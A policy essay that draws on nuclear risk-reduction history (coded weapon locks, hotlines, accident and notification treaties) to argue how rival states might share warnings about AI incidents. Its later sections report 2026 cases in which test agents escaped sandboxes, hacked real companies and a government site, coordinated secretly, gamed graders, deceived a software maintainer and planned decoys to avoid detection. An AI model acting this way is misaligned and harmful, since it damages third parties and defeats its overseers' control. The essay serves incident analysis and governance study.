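Neither Washington nor Moscow admits to wanting smallpox as a weapon, so both can fairly easily accept inspections of the last two stocks. Cooperation on nuclear weapons was harder because the two governments built them to threaten each other and guarded the designs closely. Even so, from the early 1960s they helped each other avoid nuclear accidents, mostly within the same security relationship that later produced arms control treaties. AI laboratories also hold technology that their governments value and want to keep from rivals, so in some ways this record is a closer guide to AI than disease control is.

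### Locks for a rival's bombs

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed in Europe, where a rogue officer might otherwise have used one. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous for Americans, so it made sense to share the idea with Moscow. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, and American scientists discussed them with Soviet colleagues at unofficial conferences. The Soviet Union later fitted its weapons with locks, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced it.

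Some thirty years later, Chinese weapons scientists asked about the same kind of lock, and the Clinton administration refused to share it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain such differences in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study of when states share nuclear safety and security technologies. According to Hatz, Ding compares successes and failures in American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and concludes that the key factors are how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

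A simple technology can pass from one country to another as an idea. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock was feasible and that the Americans thought it worthwhile, they could design one without seeing an American warhead. By the 1990s the best locks were deep inside the weapon, so to help China fit one, American engineers would have had to discuss how a modern warhead works, and Chinese engineers would have had to explain their own. Each side could also have learned something from the other's questions. Helping a rival with a complex technology therefore means working closely with its engineers and revealing sensitive details, which neither side will risk without considerable trust.

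Ding argues against purely political explanations, in which leaders share safety technology when they grasp that a rival's accident could hurt them. They hold back if they fear that a safer arsenal would make the rival bolder, or that helping would look like approval of its weapons. These explanations do not account well for why the United States helped Moscow but not Beijing. American officials understood the danger of an unauthorised launch at least as well in the 1990s as in 1962. They should have been more afraid of emboldening the Soviet Union, which was a much more threatening rival than China. And the Non-Proliferation Treaty already recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, so sharing a lock would hardly have conferred approval.

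Russia in the 1990s also fits Ding's argument, though less clearly. American and Soviet weapons scientists had measured each other's nuclear test explosions in 1988, so they already knew one another when the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States then gave Russia armoured blankets, rail cars and containers to protect warheads in transit, none of which revealed much about how a warhead works. A 1994 agreement also let the two countries' weapons laboratories exchange unclassified information about warhead safety. But Russia was poor, in need of help and barely a rival at the time. The scientists' trust may have been a result of better political relations rather than a separate cause of the cooperation, and there are too few cases to tell.

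China's contacts with the American laboratories grew out of personal acquaintance. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, from 1986 to 1997. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) traces one link to 1964, when the American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia were young researchers in the same group in Copenhagen. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978, and the laboratory kept the visitors away from classified areas. He later arranged for Harold Agnew, by then a former director of Los Alamos, to become the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew went as a private citizen, walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' agreement, took home some pieces of rock. The local geology affects how seismic waves from a test travel,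 so the rock was useful intelligence for Los Alamos as well as a product of friendly contact.

In 1998 American and Chinese laboratories jointly demonstrated equipment near Beijing for guarding and accounting for nuclear material, a technology much less sensitive than a warhead lock. The exchanges stopped soon afterwards, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Hecker argues that China's weapons programme did not succeed mainly through theft, and that cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state. He also acknowledges that China is now approaching the nuclear strength of Russia and the United States, to Washington's dismay. A sceptic could reply that American openness made a competitor stronger in nuclear science even if it gave away no secrets.

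The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security training outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject. In July 2026, non-governmental experts from both countries met there to continue the discussion, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026).

Hatz notes that Ding's findings are relevant to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". A laboratory could publish the outline of a mechanism that stops a model from acting without authorisation, and a rival could build its own version, as the Soviet Union did with its locks. If the mechanism worked only when engineers adapted it to a particular model's inner workings, the two sides would be closer to the position of the American and Chinese laboratories in the 1990s, and safety-capability entanglement would make each side more nervous. The easiest help to give a rival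 is therefore probably the knowledge that a danger exists and that some remedy works.

### A teleprinter between two capitals

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess which one to answer. Miller (2020) notes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that someone had proposed a direct link as early as 1958, without success. After the crisis, Washington proposed one in December 1962, Moscow accepted the following April, and the link was working by the end of August 1963. On the day the two governments signed the agreement, Kennedy (1963) described it as a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

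The hotline connected teleprinters rather than telephones, partly because a written message gave leaders time to read a careful translation before answering. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it had Moscow write in Russian and Washington in English, over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a reserve. The link needed encryption, but neither government wanted to show the other its codes. Under the annex, each side therefore supplied the key tapes for decoding the messages it sent, and both used ordinary encoding machines that revealed nothing about their own secret systems.

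The American proposal deliberately did not list every situation in which a leader might use the hotline. That flexibility would be useful for AI, since nobody can predict all the ways a system might escape control.

Leaders have used the hotline sparingly, and neither Washington nor Moscow has published a full list of its uses. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* records its use after Kennedy's assassination in 1963, during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and during the India-Pakistan war of 1971. In the best-documented case, the 1967 war, the two sides exchanged 20 messages. Washington explained what its ships in the Mediterranean were doing so that Moscow would not mistake their movements for an attack.

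Miller recounts how leaders also used the hotline for threats and pressure. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complained that Israel was still fighting in Syria after President Lyndon Johnson had passed on assurances that it had stopped. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin threatened military action, and Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the territory it wanted. In 1971 the Nixon administration sent a hotline message specifically to keep up pressure on Moscow. A fast channel speeds up threats as well as explanations, and it improves safety only when both leaders want to end the crisis. The hotline might work better for a runaway AI than it did for the wars of 1967 and 1971, because neither leader would have a client state to defend.

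### An accident agreement from the arms talks

The closest nuclear precedent for a bilateral agreement to report AI incidents came out of strategic stability talks. In September 1971, during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents and another to modernise the hotline with satellites. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) explains the concern behind the accidents agreement, which was that a malfunction, human failure, misread incident or unauthorised act could start a nuclear war despite elaborate precautions.

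Each government promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident in which one of its weapons might detonate and create a risk of war, and to try to make the weapon harmless. Each also had to give notice if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, and before launching missiles beyond its own territory in the other's direction. Neither had to explain how its weapons worked or let anyone inspect them. They had to report the event and the danger it posed to the other side, which is roughly what a government would need to know in the first hours after an AI system escaped.

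Notices were still slow to send because somebody had to draft and translate each one. A declassified American paper at the National Security Archive (1977) describes a 1976 protocol that addressed this by letting the two governments use short messages agreed in advance and represented by codes. Governments could do the same for AI by agreeing on the wording for a few likely events, so that officials would only have to fill in the details.

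In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The hotline is reserved for heads of government, while the centres carry routine traffic such as notices of missile launches and can also send unscheduled messages. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) report that staff test the line every two hours by contacting a person at the other end. They admit that the danger the centres have averted is hard to measure, but judge that the centres have proved their worth.

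These centres kept working after the talks around them stopped. In 2023, with the stability dialogue already broken off, Russia also suspended its participation in New START, but it kept giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it used the channel to warn Washington shortly before firing a new type of ballistic missile at Ukraine. A routine channel run by duty officers can survive bad relations because neither side concedes anything by using it. An AI channel would be more likely to last if it carried regular messages in quiet times rather than being reserved for a catastrophe.

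A notice also has to reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the information never reached the Russian radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia. For AI, the notice would have to reach engineers at companies and network operators.

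### Ships, aircraft and unanswered calls

American and Soviet warships harassed each other for much of the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Neither navy wanted such an incident to start a war, and in May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

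The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, use standard signals and warn of dangerous exercises. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review incidents. They kept meeting even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan badly damaged the wider relationship. Officers on both sides understood ship handling, had a professional interest in getting their crews home and could usually discuss a near miss without involving their foreign ministries.

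Much of the agreement's success came from leaving out any limits on where either navy could sail and any rules for submerged submarines, whose positions both sides most wanted to hide. The negotiators chose a hazard they could reduce by changing behaviour that both sides could see. A comparable AI agreement would leave aside what each country builds and cover conduct that others can observe, such as how fast a company must help foreign networks shut out its system.

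China and the United States have had less success with a similar approach. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provided for regular talks about safety at sea and in the air but set no rules for encounters. A hotline between the two presidents opened in June 1998. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans aboard the other aircraft landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. After the collision, American diplomats spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to take their calls.

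A telephone link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008, and in 2014 the two sides agreed on rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime consultations in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined a request from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, to speak to his counterpart. The presidents agreed to restore military contacts that November, and the consultations resumed in 2024.

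These silences have at least two explanations. A Chinese officer may lack the authority to say anything until the leadership has settled on a position, and so leave the call unanswered. China's government also objects to the purpose of the channel. The Soviet and American navies met all over the world, so both gained from safer encounters. But most encounters between China and the United States take place near China's coast, and Beijing, which would prefer American patrols there to stop, thinks rules that make them safer will encourage more of them.

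The second objection could apply to AI. A government that believes its rival is ahead and taking too many risks may not want to make those risks easier to bear. It might see an emergency line as permission for its rival to continue. If so, the line would have to come with a promise of restraint, or at least some benefit for the country that is behind. If the first explanation is right, the remedy is easier. The two governments could authorise technical staff in advance to share basic facts, such as the addresses of infected computers, without waiting for political instructions.

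### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Other countries found out two days later, when radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Moscow admitted the accident that evening in a statement of a few sentences. Governments adopted a treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had already published voluntary guidelines for reporting accidents.

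The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers accidents at listed types of facility, including reactors, fuel plants, waste sites and nuclear-powered spacecraft. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and be "of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty to notify extends to facilities run by companies under a state's jurisdiction. An AI agreement would need the same provision, since companies build most of the leading systems.

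The state must immediately tell the IAEA and every state that may be affected what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It can notify them directly or through the agency, which then informs all the other parties. It must then promptly supply the information needed to limit the harm: the cause if known, the amount and type of material released, the weather, monitoring results and the protective steps it has taken. It need supply only what it has at the time, and it may mark information as confidential. Every party must keep a contact point available around the clock.

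These provisions require rather little. The treaty does not oblige a state to report a near miss, open its plant to investigators or pay compensation. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would. The government responsible for an accident is also the first to judge whether a release matters to other states. Parties can opt out of binding dispute settlement, as Uzbekistan did in 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty register. This leniency helps to explain why the treaty has so many parties, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency puts at 136, including a few international organisations.

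Compliance is hard to judge because serious accidents are rare. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Japan informed the IAEA within hours. But the following month, South Korea complained that Japan had released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea without warning its neighbours. Japan's duty to keep the plant safe fell under another treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and Cavoski (2013) assessed its conduct under that treaty.

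A more troubling case began in September 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. No government reported a release. Safecast (2017), a volunteer radiation-monitoring group, described how French and Czech institutes used wind patterns and measurements to estimate that the source was in Russia, somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. Russia denied responsibility, but a larger international study in 2019 concluded that the source was probably the Mayak reprocessing plant in the Urals. Nobody has held Russia to account, and because the levels reaching the rest of Europe were harmless, it could have argued that the treaty did not apply even if it had admitted the leak.

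Other countries learned of the radioactive releases in 1986 and 2017 from their own instruments. Radiation crosses borders, and monitoring stations there can identify it, which gives a government a reason to admit an accident before others work out what happened. A treaty on AI incidents with the same text as the nuclear one would be weaker, because the signs of an escaped model on a foreign network could look like an ordinary cyberattack.

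### What third countries got

American and Soviet channels were fast and protected secrets because they involved only two governments. Other countries mostly had to trust those two to tell them what they needed to know. In January 1966 an American bomber collided with a refuelling aircraft over Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell near the village of Palomares. None produced a nuclear explosion, but two scattered plutonium over the fields. The 1971 accidents agreement would not have helped Spain even if it had existed then, because the United States and the Soviet Union owed its duties only to each other.

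In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, was falling out of orbit with a nuclear reactor on board. American officials had tracked it and privately asked Moscow about it. The Soviet government gave them some reassurance but did not warn Canada. The satellite broke up over Canada's north-west on 24 January, spreading radioactive debris across a huge area. Canada later claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

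The 1986 treaty would have obliged Moscow to notify Canada, either directly or through the IAEA, because it covers reactors wherever they are located. But the notice might not have been as prompt or as frank as a private message to Washington. A government is more likely to admit an embarrassing failure to one rival that already knows something about it than to more than a hundred states at once. The two arrangements are compatible, and the treaty itself invites parties to make bilateral agreements on the same subject. For AI, Washington and Beijing could exchange the sensitive details on a private line and also accept a duty to send a shorter warning to every country whose networks were at risk.

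### A duty to prevent harm abroad

A country that belongs to neither arrangement can still appeal to general international law. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in the American state of Washington. In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors whose ships had struck mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The second judgment is the more useful precedent for AI incidents because it did not depend on who had laid the mines.

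In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states (cited in Institut de Droit International, 2023). This is a duty of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable care but is not automatically at fault if harm still occurs. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court described the required standard as "stringent" (University of Auckland) and said that states must cooperate to avert the risk.

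In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, completed a set of draft articles that give the fullest statement of what reasonable care involves. Under them, states should license hazardous activities, assess the risks, notify countries likely to suffer and warn them of emergencies without delay. The articles define risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many researchers describe loss of control. But they apply only to harm with physical consequences, so they might cover a model that disabled a foreign power grid but probably not one that crashed a stock market. They also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, and a government could claim that both exceptions apply to much of what it knows about a frontier model.

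Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already requires states to regulate AI's existential risk. They rely on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a grave danger. That principle's legal status is contested, so a government could dispute that part of the argument. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, makes the more cautious claim that states arguably owe due diligence over AI agents developed or deployed on their territory. The duty would cover harm from malfunction as well as misuse, so it would include accidental loss of control.

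Even the cautious version is hard to apply, because nobody has an accepted method for keeping very capable AI under control. Courts can judge whether a smelter's owner took reasonable care because engineers know how to control fumes. With AI, a state that followed common industry practice might meet the standard and still be the source of a disaster. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, so another country could not simply take either to court.

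The law on compensation is even less developed. The International Law Commission took up harm from lawful activities in 1978 but didn't finish its principles on sharing the losses until 2006, according to a United Nations history. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars of responsible AI have concentrated on preventing harm and paid much less attention to compensation and liability, especially when the harm crosses borders. Canada was in a stronger position in 1978 because a space treaty made the launching state liable for damage on the ground, even if it had not been careless. No comparable treaty covers AI, so a country harmed by an escaped model would have to prove that the developer's government had failed to take reasonable care, and that government or the company would hold most of the evidence.

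## AI incidents and what could be disclosed about them

A country harmed by an escaped AI model would depend on evidence held by the company that built it. In 2026 several organisations faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies, and at a British government institute got into real computers or tried to. In most cases the organisations affected learned what had happened only when the testers told them. The damage was modest, but the cases are good evidence of who would first know about a loss of control and how soon they would tell others.

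Most of these accidents began in tests of hacking ability. Before releasing a model, developers want to know what a criminal could do with it, so they give it a target on a simulated network and switch off the safeguards that normally make it refuse. Safety then depends on keeping the model inside the simulation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, an American company, runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves, broke into it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release, and to a lesser extent to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

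OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and offline, but the agents found ways to leave notes for one another in a shared software store and to reach the internet through it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in their test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their notes. Agents stuck on an apparently impossible task rarely gave up, and some searched other people's computers for answers.

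From 11 July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained passwords to internal systems. OpenAI (2026) added that they had used four accounts on four other services. None of this improved their scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

Some agents read the notes, judged the hacking unethical and left. Another hesitated because Hugging Face was a real company outside its task, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

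Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but apparently didn't know whose it was. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, the day the agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second internal model that found a key the earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself new access. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July and had told Hugging Face and the public by the next day.

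OpenAI could have known what was happening sooner. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand the situation. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

### One disclosure leads to others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three cases by the next day.

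A contractor called Irregular had built the tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. One model could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company of the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, one of them at a security company, and then used that company's credentials. A third model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

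In July Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up, because the models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind. It reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and regretted relying on what the models said they believed. It also found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found no others of that severity.

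Irregular also tested models for OpenAI. OpenAI reported that Irregular told it on 29 July of a similar mistake, in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet and a fictional target had again shared its name with a real site.

One company's admission on 21 July therefore seems to have led a competitor and a shared contractor to find, within eight days, accidents that neither had noticed. Early warning in public health works similarly, with a report from one hospital prompting others to test their patients. The companies did this without a treaty, but they shared a contractor and answered to the same government, which an American and a Chinese company would not.

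### A British test and an Australian website

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several companies. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none had escaped.

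In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. Before publishing its account, AISI informed GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted.

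When AISI published its account, it could not yet say when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it had believed it was still in an exercise.

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, not to test its hacking ability. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get unpublished data from one government health body. It then broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI told the agency responsible for the service it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the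 case public in September and expressed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals* (Zimmermann, 2026).

More cases came out that month, partly because outsiders looked for them. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German software wiki, where OpenAI's agents had been swapping tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

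On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used the websites of the US financial regulator and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, though it found no access to non-public information at the regulator. The same day, the research group Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education site and activity on other federal and state websites, though it could not clearly trace some of that activity to OpenAI (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

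### Who heard, and how late

The people affected usually heard last.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July, though Hugging Face had already found the intrusion |
| OpenAI's agent at the Medicare service | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except for one organisation that Anthropic had trouble reaching |
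| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | After the August discovery |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before AISI published its account |

Australia waited 83 days to hear about the incident, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days. The company sent its email to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff at the agency that received it first looked at it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A contact point open around the clock, which the nuclear accident treaty requires of every party, would have shortened that nine-day delay.

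The longer delays came earlier, when the developers did not yet know what their own models had done. In the Medicare case, a duty to notify other countries immediately would have begun only when OpenAI's security team identified the break-in. Anthropic could not have reported its January case before August, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything either. An agreement on incident notification would therefore need to require companies to search their records, or many accidents would never be found and reported.

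The companies also decided for themselves how much to disclose. On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, and a voluntary scheme for future reports, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. With the scheme, OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

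A week before, a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had cited a New York Times report about METR and Redwood Research, the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face case. According to that report, OpenAI set the terms of the work and gave the groups data from only one week of the agents' operation. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from outside the period of its incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Foreign governments would have no such agreement and would have to rely on what the company chose to publish.

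### Could anyone have mistaken these for state attacks?

The agents at Hugging Face exploited previously unknown software flaws, divided the work among themselves and kept going for days. Security analysts would normally associate that with a well-funded team, perhaps a government's. AISI's agent hid its origin and used invented people to win a maintainer's trust. In 2024 someone did much the same to plant a back door in a compression program that many Linux computers use, and many researchers suspected a government. Anyone who traced the AISI agent's traffic would have been led to the British government.

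The Medicare break-in looks the most like espionage, because the agent took non-public data from a government service. Australia is an ally of the United States, and its prime minister could speak directly to the head of the company. If Chinese officials found an American company's agent in a ministry's database, they would have little reason to believe that it had only been researching health spending, and even less if the company had known for a month without telling them.

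Deliberate spying could also be mistaken for an accident. A government whose spies had left traces could blame an AI agent that had acted outside its instructions, and every real accident that a company reports makes this excuse more plausible. A warning between rivals would therefore need to include evidence the other side can check, such as a record of the agent's instructions.

These accidents have not yet tested relations between rivals. The publicly named victims are in friendly countries, and Anthropic did not name the organisations its models entered or the countries they are in.

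### What the cases prove about losing control

None of the incidents was a loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' narrow sense, because people stopped the agents, within an hour in AISI's case. Anthropic found no goals in its models beyond their assigned exercises, and reported that no model had copied itself elsewhere in the first three cases.

Much of the behaviour is also due to testing conditions. In a similar test, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it puts around ChatGPT cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's first search found six runs in which a model entered outside systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in about one run in 12, after giving its agents open internet access and, in some runs, a mistaken impression that the puzzle had no legitimate solution. The two rates are not strictly comparable,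 because AISI included failed attempts and the models and tests differed, but a gap that large suggests no single rate applies to AI agents in general.

The cases show that the abilities and the inclination exist outside contrived scenarios. They involved models from two developers, and in Australia an agent with an innocent assignment broke into a government system. Knowing that a target was real did not reliably stop a model. The Anthropic model that attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target recognised that the company was real, but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic also found that some of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

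The events inside OpenAI are probably more worrying than those at Hugging Face, because a company has to control its own computers to stop a runaway system, and the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's. Some agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group, which they called a "swarm". Senator Blumenthal's letter adds that agents showed concern about being caught and planned to use some of their number as decoys. Extrapolating from this, a more capable model with the same habits might be much harder to stop. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

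In the laboratory games, a warning helped groups cooperate when it was precise about where the danger lay. These incidents show fairly precisely which conditions lead agents astray, such as impossible tasks, missing safeguards and a path to the internet. They do not show how capable a model must be before people can no longer regain control, which is the threshold governments would most like to know. They also involve only American models, and Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents without looking for them or publishing what they found.

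### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, start from the idea that the risk of working with a rival depends on the subject. They judge an area of research by whether joint work on it could

- advance dangerous capabilities in the world as a whole,
- help the rival more than oneself,
- expose sensitive information, or
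- give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw.

They compare four areas and find two suitable for cooperation. The table gives their verdict on each area, an example of it, and an example of how cooperation on it might go wrong.

| Area | For example | What might go wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking that a data centre is doing only what its owner declared | Checking equipment could leak secrets or contain a hidden flaw | Suitable |
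| Protocols and good practice | Agreed rules for when to halt a test | Little, since the rules can leave out how a model works | Suitable |
| Infrastructure | Shared systems for identifying and controlling AI agents | A rival's engineers would work close to systems in use | More doubtful |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of whether a model can help build weapons | The tests could reveal what each side's models can do, or what to aim for | More doubtful |

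The 2026 incidents mostly support this ranking. The companies and AISI largely drew lessons about protocol, such as checking the internet connection before a test, watching the test as it runs and telling the model which targets are off limits. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A Chinese laboratory could adopt that rule without learning anything about OpenAI's models.

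Most of the accidents happened during evaluations. If an agent had escaped during a joint American and Chinese hacking exercise, each side would have suspected the other of arranging it. Each would also have seen how well the other's models could attack. Sharing the results of such tests is delicate because it would reveal the same capabilities, but laboratories could still tell each other how to keep agents from escaping during tests.

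### When a safety method is also a commercial one

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. In a well-known example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way in 2017 to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly because they wanted systems to do what people actually want. In 2022 *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI used a similar technique to train ChatGPT.

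The Hugging Face case involves a newer form of the same problem. Fortune (2026) describes the agents' conduct as an extended version of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. If an agent can get the same reward for copying a hidden answer as for solving the problem, training teaches it to copy. Closing the loophole makes the model safer, because it no longer practises breaking rules, and better at programming, because only real solutions earn the reward. A rival that learned how to close the loophole would get both benefits.

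How much a disclosure gives away depends on its content. Disclosing that agents cheat more on impossible tasks helps a rival avoid an accident but does little to make its models more capable. Disclosing a monitoring system that reads an agent's reasoning and stops suspicious actions gives away more, because it would let a company run more agents with fewer staff, though the agents themselves would be no more capable. Disclosing training methods gives away the most. This fits Ding's finding that rivals share simple safety ideas more readily than complex technologies.

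The companies' own statements suggest how much can be disclosed about an incident. OpenAI described the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, listed the patterns of behaviour behind the break-in and published fragments of the agents' reasoning, but it did not publish the model's parameters or a training recipe. Anthropic publicly released the record of the Mythos 5 run, from which a Chinese engineer could learn how a model's reasoning can lead it to carry out an attack.

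But such accounts describe symptoms better than causes. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a definitive root cause, so a foreign laboratory reading a summary is unlikely to find one. The laboratory could still use the summary to test whether its own models reason in the same way.

### Publishing whatever China does

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, has proposed that alignment research be published whatever China does. This would require no negotiation or verification. An escaped Chinese model could harm Americans too, so the United States gains from safer Chinese laboratories even if China shares nothing in return. Published research would also reach developers of open-weight models in countries that no bilateral agreement would cover.

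The main objection is that much alignment research is hard to separate from capabilities research, so publishing it would speed up China's progress. Supporters of a race might add that a smaller American lead leaves less time to spend on safety.

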